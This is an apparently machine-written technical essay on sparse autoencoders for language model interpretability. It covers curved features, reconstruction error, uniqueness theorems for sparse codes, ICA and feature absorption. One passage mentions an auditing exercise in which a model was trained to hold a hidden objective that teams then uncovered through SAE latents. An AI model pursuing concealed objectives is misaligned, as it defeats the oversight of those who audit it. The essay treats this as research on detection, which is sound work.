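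A sparse fit tends to break a circle into many atoms. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and codes must be non-negative. Four atoms, pointing both ways along two axes, reconstruct every position exactly, but most positions need two active coefficients, and the L1 norm can reach 1.41. With 20 atoms spaced evenly around the circle, one active coefficient reconstructs any position with a squared error below 0.025, and the L1 norm never exceeds 1. Penalizing either the number of active coefficients or the L1 norm therefore favors the 20 atoms, even though the feature has only two dimensions.

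Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs the whole curve or surface. In shattering, separate atoms cover separate stretches of it. In dilution, many atoms overlap, but no small group is enough to reconstruct it. They mixed known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, into artificial activity vectors and fitted SAEs with different limits on the number of active latents. Capture was best near a limit of four, the number they had used to build the data. Lower limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution.

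They then fitted five types of SAE to Llama 3.1 8B and looked at features such as colors, temperatures and years. On average, the reconstruction kept improving until it used many more atoms than the feature had dimensions, which indicates dilution. For years, some latents followed the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone reading the top examples for one of these latents would probably not guess that it helps represent time. Changing one latent may also move the activity off the curve instead of along it, which might explain why steering with single latents often works badly.

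### A ring or seven points?

The seven weekdays can lie on a circle even if the model doesn't use the positions between them. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses these positions. They drew a smooth curve through the average activity for each weekday and moved the activity along it in equal increments at layer 2. Each increment had a small effect at layer 28 near a day and a large effect between days, so the response looked like a series of steps. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it moved the activity at a late layer, close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also saw a smoother response.

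Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between weekdays might represent the time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday towards its neighbor. They reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but moving it the same distance off the ring, along the direction separating late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

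When a sentence was less definite about which of two days it meant, the activity moved towards the center of the circle along the line from one of the days, rather than around the circle towards the other. Uncertainty about the day therefore did not fill the gaps between days either.

If this is right, an SAE with one atom per weekday divides the feature in the same places as the model does, and the angles between the atoms preserve the order of the days. The seven steps are weaker evidence than the failure to find anything in the gaps, because researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks the states a model uses. Weekdays are also a discrete concept. Colors and other continuous features, which Gupta and colleagues left for future work, may well behave differently.

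### Features that are always on or depend on others

The decoder of an SAE usually includes a constant vector, which can account for a feature that is always active at the same strength. If the strength varies, the feature takes up one of the active coefficients in every code. A code has room for a few such features, but not for a component that is always active and varies across hundreds of dimensions. A code with 60 active atoms can't fully represent such a component, so much of it ends up in the reconstruction error.

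*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used artificial data in which five features varied over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents, k, explained 80% of a feature's variance only when k was larger than the feature's number of dimensions.

The model of a sparse sum also requires a feature to have the same direction whatever else is active. Suppose a network used one direction for "pink" with elephants and another for "pink" with balls. A sparse fit could return an atom for each combination, and the dictionary would have no atom for pink in general. (Features that imply one another cause a different problem, which comes from the sparsity penalty.)

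A vector's meaning can also depend on its length. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found such cases, which they call onion features, in recurrent networks trained on synthetic tasks. If short and long vectors in the same direction mean different things, a single atom may cover both. A label based on the inputs with the highest coefficients would then describe only what the long vector means.

### What the encoder assumes

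Hindupur and colleagues argue that an SAE's encoder restricts the kinds of feature its latents can isolate. They examine each latent's receptive field, the set of activity vectors that activate it. A ReLU encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent and sets negative values to zero, so each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU uses a learned threshold instead of zero, but the boundary is still flat. TopK keeps the k largest values, so whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' values. Their own encoder, SpaDE, activates the latents whose learned points are near the activity vector.

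| Encoder | Where a latent is active | What this assumes about features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each feature from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges around certain directions | Features differ in angle and have equal dimension |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Distance separates the features |

To test this, they generated clusters of points in two dimensions, some near the origin and some far from it. A flat boundary can separate a far cluster from the rest, but not a near cluster surrounded by others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of 1 on a far cluster and at most 0.5 on a near one. The best SpaDE latent scored 1 on both. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, even though its receptive fields are more flexible than ReLU's.

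Hindupur and colleagues show that two encoders can divide the same activity differently because of the encoders' own geometry. If an encoder only allows latents that are separable by flat boundaries, finding such latents is not evidence that the network's features are separable that way. Their experiments don't support the stronger conclusion that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all", because they mostly score single latents, and a feature that no single latent isolates may still be recoverable from several together. The features they tested were also mutually exclusive, unlike most features in a language model, and they designed SpaDE for the two difficulties they tested. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE in general, and they warn that it can produce overly specialized latents.

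### What SAEs leave out

Gao and colleagues (2024) found that as SAEs get more latents, their error, the difference between an activity vector and its reconstruction, falls towards a constant above zero. This suggests that having too few latents isn't the only cause of the error, and they speculated that some of the activity has a denser structure. Engels and colleagues followed this up by studying the error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

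A linear map from the activity vector to the SAE's error vector predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, when tested on about 97,000 vectors not used for fitting. A linear function also predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The error is therefore not just random noise. Larger and smaller SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

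To explain this, Engels and colleagues assume that activity is a sparse sum plus a dense part. The error then has three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned, the dense part, and mistakes in the features it has learned. They argue that a linear map should capture most of the first two and little of the third. To test this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions, whose atoms are known, as real activity and added noise to imitate the dense part or the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the dense part and the mistakes correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But a similar experiment with sums of random vectors did not work, so the method depends on real activity resembling SAE reconstructions.

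In the middle layers, the linearly predictable error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the rest of the error stayed about constant for a given number of active latents. The researchers attribute this constant remainder mostly to the SAE's mistakes, not to a dense part of the activity that isn't a sparse sum. Their evidence for a dense part is that some linearly predictable error seems likely to remain however wide the SAE gets, which they extrapolate from the widths they tested.

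Further experiments suggest that the two components differ slightly. An SAE trained on the linear component left 54% of its variance unexplained, while one trained on the nonlinear component left 59%. The first SAE's latents were also about five percentage points more interpretable. Using a stronger procedure to find the codes, with the dictionary held fixed, reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear component. So if that component consists of the SAE's mistakes, a weak encoder is not the main cause.

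Adding either component back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that component's size. This is a problem for the usual statement of the premise, which treats whatever the sparse sum leaves out as a small amount of noise.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In a 2024 post, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith argues that the evidence supports only a weak version of the superposition hypothesis. Engels and colleagues summarize this version as the claim that some features, but not necessarily all, have linear representations.

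This seems to describe the evidence correctly. Finding a direction for truth or an atom for Arabic script shows that some features are linear, but more such findings would not show that all are. Circles and onion features are counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a single direction. If the activity also has a dense part, even a complete list of linear features would leave something out.

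A possible reply to Smith is that a sparse linear description can be useful without being complete. Bhalla and colleagues make a similar point, though not in answer to Smith. They argue that an SAE with good reconstructions must preserve the geometry of the activity, so the question is whether it organizes that geometry usefully. Li and colleagues mention a case in which an SAE was useful. Researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. One team found it quickly by looking at which SAE latents were active during worrying behavior and then at training examples that activated the same latents.

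For that purpose, a few informative latents were enough. Showing that a model has *no* hidden objective is harder, because the objective might be in the part of the activity that the dictionary misses. Good reconstruction does little to rule this out, since it preserves the geometry only up to an error that affects the model's output. The weak hypothesis therefore justifies using SAEs to look for features, but not assuming that the latents include all of them.

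### Checks on the error and on groups of atoms

A practitioner can first fit a linear map from activity to the SAE's reconstruction error and measure how much of the error it predicts on new data. If it predicts a lot, the SAE is missing whole directions, unless its reconstructions are just too short, a common problem called shrinkage. Shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point the same way as the activity vector. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the two, so shrinkage was not the main cause.

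The next step is to repeat the measurement with wider SAEs that have the same number of active latents. If the error shrinks with width, it probably comes from features the smaller SAE hadn't learned. If it stays constant, widening the SAE further is unlikely to help. Training a second SAE on the error can show whether the error contains anything interpretable, and listing the tokens with the largest errors shows which inputs the original SAE reconstructs badly.

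To find curved features, one has to group the atoms first. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with high cosine similarity, and this is how they found the circles. Bhalla and colleagues argue that it can miss groups, because atoms that cover different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. They prefer to look at which latents are active together, using a model from physics called the Ising model. With sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, it assigns each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

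exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct association between latents i and j after accounting for the others. Within a group, positive values of Jᵢⱼ suggest capture, and strongly negative values suggest shattering, where the latents replace one another. A mixture of the two suggests dilution.

In a test on nine latents, three each for colors, days and temperatures, these values separated the groups well and cosine similarity did not. But the test was very small, and Li and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2b, latents active in the same stretches of text tend to have atoms pointing in similar directions, so both methods are worth trying. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping after the fit a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

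Given a group of atoms, one can reconstruct the activity from those atoms alone and plot the result. Engels and colleagues give two measures of whether a two-dimensional shape is irreducible. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which is near zero if the shape splits into independent parts. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, which is high if the shape is a mixture of separate features. A shape that looks irreducible on both measures is better treated as one feature than as a list of atoms.

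If the shape is a smooth curve, one should also check whether real inputs occupy the spaces between its known values. The surrounding text can make these spaces look occupied when they are not. In excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, Gupta and colleagues found that the activity for each day was so scattered that neighboring days overlapped. They replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activity of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven separate clusters.

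## When data have only one sparse explanation

Even if a system's activity is a sparse sum of fixed directions, more than one such sum may fit the recordings. In the earlier dictionary with atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), the activity vector (0.8, 0.6) could come from d₃ alone or from d₁ and d₂ together. A sparse fit will use d₃ alone in both cases, because the coefficients then have an L1 norm of 1 instead of 1.4.

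Several theorems give conditions under which this mistake is impossible. If the true codes are sparse enough, no other codes fit as well while being equally sparse. In the example, the true code had two active atoms in a two-dimensional space, which is too many to meet this condition. No uniqueness theorem establishes whether a real system's codes are sparse enough.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

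The easier problem is to find the codes when the dictionary is known. This problem is central to compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. The basic requirement, called the spark condition, is that no two different k-sparse codes give the same vector. The three atoms satisfy it for k = 1 but, as the example shows, not for k = 2.

The term "spark" comes from *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003). The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof that a code with fewer than spark/2 active atoms is the sparsest possible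 for the vector it produces. If two different codes give the same vector, the dictionary maps their difference to zero, so the difference has at least as many non-zero coefficients as the spark. The two codes together must have at least that many, so if one has fewer than half, the other has more than half. The spark condition for k-sparse codes therefore holds whenever the spark is greater than 2k.

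Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. The three atoms have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom. A dictionary with independent Gaussian entries has the maximum spark with probability 1. With such a dictionary for a layer of 512 neurons, codes with up to 256 active atoms would be unique, however many atoms the dictionary had.

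Computing the spark of a learned dictionary is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. The spark is also only 2 if the dictionary contains an atom and its exact opposite, a familiar feature of SAEs, because those two atoms are linearly dependent. Requiring non-negative codes helps only when a single atom is active, because coefficients of 3 and 2 on the opposite atoms give the same vector as coefficients of 1 and 0.

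Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, written μ. Suppose that p atoms of length 1 are linearly dependent, and let c be the largest absolute weight in the sum that makes zero. Take the inner product of this sum with the atom that has this weight. The atom itself contributes c in absolute value, and the others contribute at most (p − 1)μc. They can cancel it only if (p − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is the sparsest possible if it has fewer than

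½(1 + 1/μ)

active atoms. Under the same condition, as Bruckstein and colleagues prove, minimizing the L1 norm among the exact codes finds the sparsest code. A greedy method that adds one atom at a time finds it too.

Coherence gives a much weaker guarantee. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the coherence μ can't be lower than about 0.041, so it guarantees uniqueness for at most 12 active atoms even in the best possible dictionary. A single pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 1/3 reduces this limit to one. The guarantee usually won't cover learned dictionaries with related atoms, but their codes may still be unique.

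### Codes that are nearly ambiguous

The spark condition is all or nothing. Two codes might give vectors that differ by a tiny amount, and even slight noise would then make them impossible to tell apart. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring the dictionary to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse codes:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

Comparing two k-sparse codes requires this to hold for every z with up to 2k non-zero coefficients, because the difference between the codes can have that many. If δ is less than 1 and both codes rebuild the same recording to within a distance ε, the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. For k = 1, the overlap between d₁ and d₃ gives the three atoms δ = 0.8, so two codes with one active atom each can differ by up to about 4.5ε.

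Checking the property means checking every combination of atoms, which is why Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version that covers only the combinations an SAE's codes actually produce. For random dictionaries, mathematicians have proved that it holds with high probability if

n ≥ C k log(m/k),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n, m or k. With m = 4,096 and k = 40, the right-hand side is about 185C. Doubling the number of atoms adds only about 28C. A system could therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions and still allow accurate recovery, provided that few are active at once. But the result concerns random directions, and nothing guarantees that training produces a dictionary with the same property.

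### Learning the dictionary as well

When the dictionary is also unknown, uniqueness depends on the available recordings as well as the atoms. The number of atoms must be limited, because a dictionary with a separate atom for every recording would reconstruct each recording perfectly with one active atom. The recordings must also rule out every other dictionary of the permitted size.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that a dictionary and its sparse codes can be uniquely recovered from data. One of their aims was to explain why sparse fits to compressed image patches recover the codes of the original patches. Their theorem assumes that the recordings are exactly y = Da, where the codes a are k-sparse and the dictionary D satisfies the spark condition. Given enough suitable recordings, any dictionary D′ of the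 same size that rebuilds all of them exactly with k-sparse codes must have the same atoms and codes as D, apart from their order and scale.

The theorem applies whichever algorithm produced D′, and D′ need not satisfy the spark condition. It does not imply that any algorithm will find an exact solution.

The proof is simple for k = 1. Let the recordings be the atoms themselves, d₁, …, dₘ. Suppose that another dictionary D′ also has m atoms and rebuilds each recording with only one of them. Then every dᵢ is a multiple of some atom of D′, and the multiple is nonzero because the spark condition rules out dᵢ = 0.

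D′ cannot use the same atom, d′, for two of the recordings. If d₁ = c₁d′ and d₂ = c₂d′, then d₁ = (c₁/c₂)d₂, so a code that uses only d₁ would give the same vector as a code that uses only d₂, which violates the spark condition. The m recordings therefore require m different atoms of D′. Since D′ has exactly m atoms, each is a multiple of a different atom of D, and the two dictionaries differ only in order and scale. For any further recording, rescaling and reordering the D′ code gives a 1-sparse code for D, and the spark condition allows only one such code.

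With larger k, a recording no longer reveals an atom directly. Suppose there are ten atoms and two are active in each recording. Recordings with support {1, 2} lie in the plane spanned by d₁ and d₂. Another dictionary might reconstruct one of these recordings with one pair of its atoms and the next with a different pair, and then its atoms need not lie in that plane.

Ten atoms form only 45 pairs, so by the pigeonhole principle, at least two of any 46 recordings from the plane must use the same pair of D′ atoms. If no two recordings are multiples of each other, these two span the whole plane, so the pair of D′ atoms must span it too.

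Doing this for every support matches each plane in D with a plane in D′. The planes for {1, 2} and {1, 3} share only the line through d₁, so the matching planes in D′ must share the same line. Hillar and Sommer show that this line also contains one of the D′ atoms, which reduces the problem to the case k = 1. For larger k, they start with k-dimensional spaces and repeat the step, lowering the dimension by one each time until only lines are left.

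### How many recordings are enough?

With m atoms and k active, there are "m choose k" possible supports, which is 45 for m = 10 and k = 2. Hillar and Sommer construct a set of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. The number of codes in the set is k times the square of the number of supports, or 2 × 45² = 4,050 in this example. That is 90 codes per support, more than the 46 required for the pigeonhole step.

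Random coefficients reduce the number of recordings needed to k + 1 for each support, or 135 in total. Three recordings with random coefficients almost never lie in one plane unless they have the same support in D. Each pair of D′ atoms spans at most a plane, so it can account for three recordings only if they share a support, and it can't account for more because each support has only three. Since there are 45 pairs and 135 recordings, every pair must account for exactly three, and the planes of D′ again match those of D.

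This assumes that someone arranges for three recordings with each support. If the supports are random too, Hillar and Sommer give 135/β recordings as enough, where β is the permitted probability of failure. For a 5% failure rate, this is 2,700 recordings. That is far more than needed in this case, since about 500 random recordings would have a 95% chance of including three with each support.

An SAE with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active at a time, has about 10⁹⁶ possible supports. Bricken and colleagues fitted SAEs to 8 billion activity vectors from a one-layer transformer, and those vectors can have at most 8 billion different supports. No data set will ever meet the conditions of these theorems for a dictionary with 4,096 atoms and 40 active.

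However, while these counts guarantee recovery, it is also possible with far fewer recordings. Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data than their estimates. The shortfall in an SAE's training data is therefore not evidence that its dictionary is wrong, though it does mean the theorem can't be used to argue that the dictionary is right.

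### Noise and a smaller set of supports

Real recordings are noisy, and no SAE reconstructs them perfectly. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that if an SAE that keeps the k largest latents achieves exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, its dictionary has a spark greater than 2k. But SAEs for language models typically leave a substantial error. One that explains 85% of the variance leaves an error about 39% as long as a typical activity vector, measured from the mean.

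*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the uniqueness theorem to noisy data. If the noise is below a certain threshold, any dictionary of the right size that fits the recordings to within the noise must have atoms close to the true ones, and the codes are also close to the true ones. The error in the atoms is at most a constant times the noise.

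Suppose that each recording is twice one of the three atoms plus noise of length at most 0.1, and that a second dictionary reconstructs each recording to within 0.1 using one of its own atoms. Each reconstruction is then within 0.2 of twice the true atom. Half the reconstruction, which is a rescaled atom from the second dictionary, is therefore within 0.1 of the true atom.

Above the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds because a fit could merge different atoms. For example, if two perpendicular atoms each appear alone with a coefficient of 1, their average is about 0.71 from both, so a fit that tolerates errors of this size could replace them with that average. The theorem also assumes that the noise in every recording stays within a limit. Garfinkle and Hillar note that typical random noise may do much less damage than the worst noise within that limit.

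The other improvement is that recovery doesn't require every possible combination of atoms. A set of supports is enough if every atom appears in the same number of them and if, for each atom, the supports that contain it have no other atom in common. The second condition is called the singleton intersection property. For example, if ten atoms are arranged in a circle, the pairs of neighbors meet both conditions. Atom 2 appears in {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which share only atom 2. The planes spanned by these two pairs therefore meet in the line through d₂, as the proof requires.

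This arrangement has 10 supports instead of 45. With 46 recordings for each, to make the pigeonhole step work, the total is 460.

| Recordings (m = 10, k = 2) | Number per support | Supports used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed codes, no noise | 90 | 45 | 4,050 |
| Random coefficients, no noise | 3 | 45 | 135 |
| Constructed codes, noise allowed | 46 | 10 | 460 |

The constructed codes work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, while the 135 random recordings work with probability 1 for any given dictionary that satisfies it.

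Garfinkle and Hillar obtain the same guarantee, with more data, when the fit minimizes the total number of active coefficients over all recordings instead of fixing the number of active atoms in each code. In the circular example, 246 recordings per support, or 2,460 in total, would be enough.

The dictionary can be recovered without satisfying the full spark condition, as long as the atoms in any two of the supports used are linearly independent when taken together. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions, where the first five point along the axes and the sixth is d₆ = d₁ + d₃ + d₅. This dictionary fails the spark condition for k = 2, because d₁ + d₃ = d₆ − d₅. But if only neighboring pairs around the circle occur, d₁ and d₃ are never the active pair, and the dictionary is still recoverable.

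Garfinkle and Hillar think that needing fewer supports "lends some legitimacy to the use of the model in practice". It removes the implausible requirement that every combination of features should occur. But the number of recordings needed per support remains enormous for a large dictionary, because a rival code could still use any of its own supports. With 4,096 atoms arranged in a circle and 40 neighboring atoms active at a time, there are only 4,096 supports, but the theorem requires about 10⁹⁸ recordings with each. The number is much smaller if rival codes can be assumed to use a limited set of supports. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the probability of success quickly approached 1 once the number of recordings passed a small fraction of the theoretical figure.

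### When the dictionary has too many atoms

Researchers don't know how many features a network has, so they will rarely choose the right dictionary size. Garfinkle and Hillar show that part of the true dictionary may still be recoverable if the fitted one is too large. If each of the m true atoms appears in r supports and the fitted dictionary has q extra atoms, then the fitted dictionary contains at least m − (r − 1)q of the true atoms, up to the error from noise.

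In the example with ten atoms and neighboring pairs, r is 2. A dictionary of 11 atoms must contain at least nine of the true ones, and a dictionary of 12 must contain at least eight. (The number of recordings per support also has to rise, since the larger dictionary has more pairs.)

This tolerance depends heavily on the supports. With 4,096 atoms in a circle and 40 neighbors active, r is 40, so each extra atom lowers the guarantee by 39, and an excess of 106 atoms, only 2.6%, eliminates it. If the atoms are instead arranged in a 64 by 64 grid, with the rows and columns as supports, each atom appears in only two supports, and the guarantee lasts until the dictionary is nearly twice the right size. But nobody designs the supports in a language model's activity, and the theorem doesn't identify which of the fitted atoms are the true ones.

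### Features that never appear alone

The singleton intersection property fails if some feature is active only when a particular other feature is active too. In the simplest case, two features always occur together. We can then recover the plane that contains both directions from the recordings, but any other two directions that span the plane could rebuild the same recordings with the same number of active atoms. An L1 penalty may still favor one pair, but which pair depends on how the strengths of the two features vary. If the strengths always have the same ratio, a single atom can replace both.

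Having too few kinds of support causes the same trouble even if no two features always occur together. Take three linearly independent atoms and suppose that the only supports are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The first atom is recoverable because it lies where the two planes meet. But one could replace d₂ with d₂ + 0.5d₁, since

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ = (a₁ − 0.5a₂)d₁ + a₂(d₂ + 0.5d₁).

The new code also has at most two active atoms. More recordings with the same supports would not resolve this ambiguity, but recordings with the support {2, 3} would, because the new dictionary would need three atoms to reconstruct them.

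In the last example, d₂ is active only when d₁ is. Features of language often have this relationship, because a specific feature implies a more general one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) discusses base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Suppose a network has a general direction for base64, d₁, and adds a second direction, d₂, when the encoded data are ASCII characters. As in the earlier example with the recording (1, 1), using a single atom along d₁ + d₂ gives a lower L1 penalty than using two separate atoms. The fit therefore has one atom for ASCII in base64 and another for the rest of base64, but none that is active on base64 in general.

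Dorrell proves that this follows generally from the L1 objective with non-negative codes. In an optimal dictionary, no atom is active only when another is active. For two atoms at an angle θ, Dorrell takes the second coefficient's values in recordings where the first is zero, subtracts the coefficient's mean, and divides by the distance between its mean and its minimum. A value of −1 then means that the second atom is as inactive as it ever gets. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest of these values. If the second atom is never active without the first, the only value is −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two atoms would have to be the same.

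The condition also shows which features are stable. Independent sparse features satisfy it whatever the angle between their directions, because each one takes its full range of values while the other is off. Two features that are never off at the same time may violate it if their directions are similar, and the fit can then merge them. Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on artificial data, and the dictionaries kept the original features only where the condition held.

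The singleton intersection property requires that no *true* feature is active only when another is. An optimal dictionary has the corresponding property whatever the true features are like, because the objective enforces it. Dorrell finds that SAEs satisfy these conditions on their own training data. This is evidence that the optimization worked, but it doesn't show whether the network has hierarchical features.

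### Independence instead of sparsity

Independent component analysis (ICA) obtains a unique dictionary from a different assumption, that the coefficients are statistically independent of one another. Its basic form also assumes that there are as many atoms as dimensions and that the atoms are linearly independent. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that the atoms are then identifiable as long as at most one coefficient has a Gaussian distribution.

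Independent Gaussian coefficients with equal variance are a problem because rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 are too. Rotating the atoms by 45 degrees and using these new coefficients would give recordings with exactly the same distribution, so even unlimited data would not distinguish the two dictionaries. Such codes are also not sparse, since a Gaussian coefficient is almost never exactly zero.

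Other distributions do change when mixed. If two independent coefficients have equal variance and a kurtosis of 20, their sum has a kurtosis of 10. ICA algorithms can therefore look for the directions in which the activity is least Gaussian. Sparse coefficients suit this method because their distributions have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Garfinkle and Hillar illustrate their theory with FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm. They generated data from 64 known atoms, with eight active in each sample, and FastICA recovered the atoms with errors that grew as they added noise.

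Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover atoms even when their coefficients aren't sparse. For example, coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1 are almost never zero, but mixtures of them are closer to Gaussian than the original coefficients are, and ICA uses that difference to find the atoms. Sparse dictionary learning can't use it, and its uniqueness theorems don't apply to dense codes.

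Unlike independent component analysis (ICA), the theorems of Hillar and Sommer don't require features to be independent. Two features may be strongly correlated as long as the necessary combinations of active features occur. This helps with language, where features for Paris and France would hardly be independent. Sparse dictionaries can also be overcomplete, which basic ICA doesn't allow. A researcher therefore has to decide whether it is more believable that a given system's variables are independent or that few of them are active at once, in sufficiently varied combinations.

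### Nonlinear mixing

Both approaches assume that the features combine linearly. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough to identify the features if the recordings can be any nonlinear function of them, because many different sets of independent variables could always have produced the same data.

It is easy to construct different independent variables that explain the same recordings. Suppose the original two are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. We replace each value with the value at the same percentile of a Gaussian distribution, rotate the resulting pair by 45 degrees, and convert the new values back into percentiles. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes about (0.82, 0.82). The new variables are also independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on both old ones. Since the mixing function is unknown,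 we can adjust it to undo the change, and the recordings stay exactly the same.

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues studied this problem in representation learning. They examined methods that try to learn separate variables for properties such as an object's shape, size and position from unlabeled images, and proved that this is impossible in general without further assumptions about the models and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Nelson and colleagues, who include Locatello, compare the instability of SAEs to this result.

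The comparison is limited because the construction above uses variables with continuous distributions, so it doesn't directly cover features that are exactly zero most of the time. SAEs also have a linear decoder, which rules out arbitrary nonlinear mixing. This restriction is a large part of why a unique answer is possible, but it is justified only if the network's features add in the activity vector. If they interact nonlinearly at the recording site, a stable linear dictionary could still describe the activity well, but these theorems wouldn't justify identifying its atoms with the features.

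## Choosing the penalty, its strength and the dictionary size

The uniqueness theorems assume we know how many features a system has and how many are active at once. Someone fitting a dictionary to real recordings knows neither number and has to choose both, along with the form of the sparsity penalty. These choices affect which directions the fit returns, and the settings with the best score can return the wrong directions.

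### L1 and L0

L1 charges for the size of every coefficient. Suppose an atom would explain a recording exactly with a coefficient of 1. With λ = 0.2, the fit chooses the coefficient z that minimizes

(1 − z)² + 0.2|z|.

For positive z the slope of this expression is −2(1 − z) + 0.2, which is zero at z = 0.9. The reconstruction is therefore 10% too short, even though a perfect one was available. If the atoms are at right angles, L1 subtracts λ/2 from the size of every coefficient and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. This shrinkage, mentioned earlier, affects weak features most, since a coefficient of 0.2 loses half its size, and so it changes the ratios between coefficients.

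The L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each active atom, whatever the size of its coefficient. If the atoms are at right angles, the best code keeps a coefficient at full size when its square exceeds λ and otherwise sets it to 0. For λ = 0.2 the cutoff is about 0.45, so a coefficient of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and one of 0.4 becomes 0. L0 avoids shrinkage but is much harder to minimize than L1. With L1 and a fixed dictionary, every local minimum for the codes is also a global one, which is a large part of L1's appeal.

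The L1 penalty also depends on the earlier condition that every atom has length 1. Templeton and colleagues removed this condition by multiplying each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same optimal dictionaries apart from scale, so any improvement from the change must come from easier training.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Newer SAEs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest values for each recording. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of recordings, so k is only the average number of active latents per recording.

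Suppose k is 2, and the encoder computes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 for one recording and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for another. TopK keeps two values for each, so it drops the 0.6 and keeps the 0.2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six, which gives the first recording three active latents and the second one. BatchTopK seems more sensible if some inputs contain more features than others, but during training, whether a latent is active depends on which other recordings are in the batch. After training, researchers replace the rule with a single threshold for all latents.

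JumpReLU in effect applies the L0 cutoff with a separate learned threshold for each latent. It still needs a sparsity penalty, because nothing else in the objective would raise the thresholds.

Unlike L1, none of these methods subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient, but they all favor codes with few active latents, which causes a more serious problem than shrinkage.

### Absorption

Suppose, as in the earlier base64 example, that a system has a feature p and a more specific feature c that occurs only with p. Here, c occurs on 30% of p's inputs. The two features have directions at right angles, and each has strength 1 when it occurs. The true dictionary, {p, c}, uses one atom for 70% of p's inputs and two for the other 30%.

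The dictionary {p, (p + c)/√2} reconstructs the same recordings exactly. When both features are present, it uses only its second atom, with a coefficient of √2.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction loss | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, c} | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| {p, (p + c)/√2} | 0 | 1.0 | 1.12 |

The wrong dictionary has the same reconstruction loss as the true one and a lower penalty under both L0 and L1, so no positive λ makes the true dictionary score better. The latent for p looks like a detector for p but is off on 30% of the inputs that contain p, because the other latent has absorbed p's direction on those inputs.

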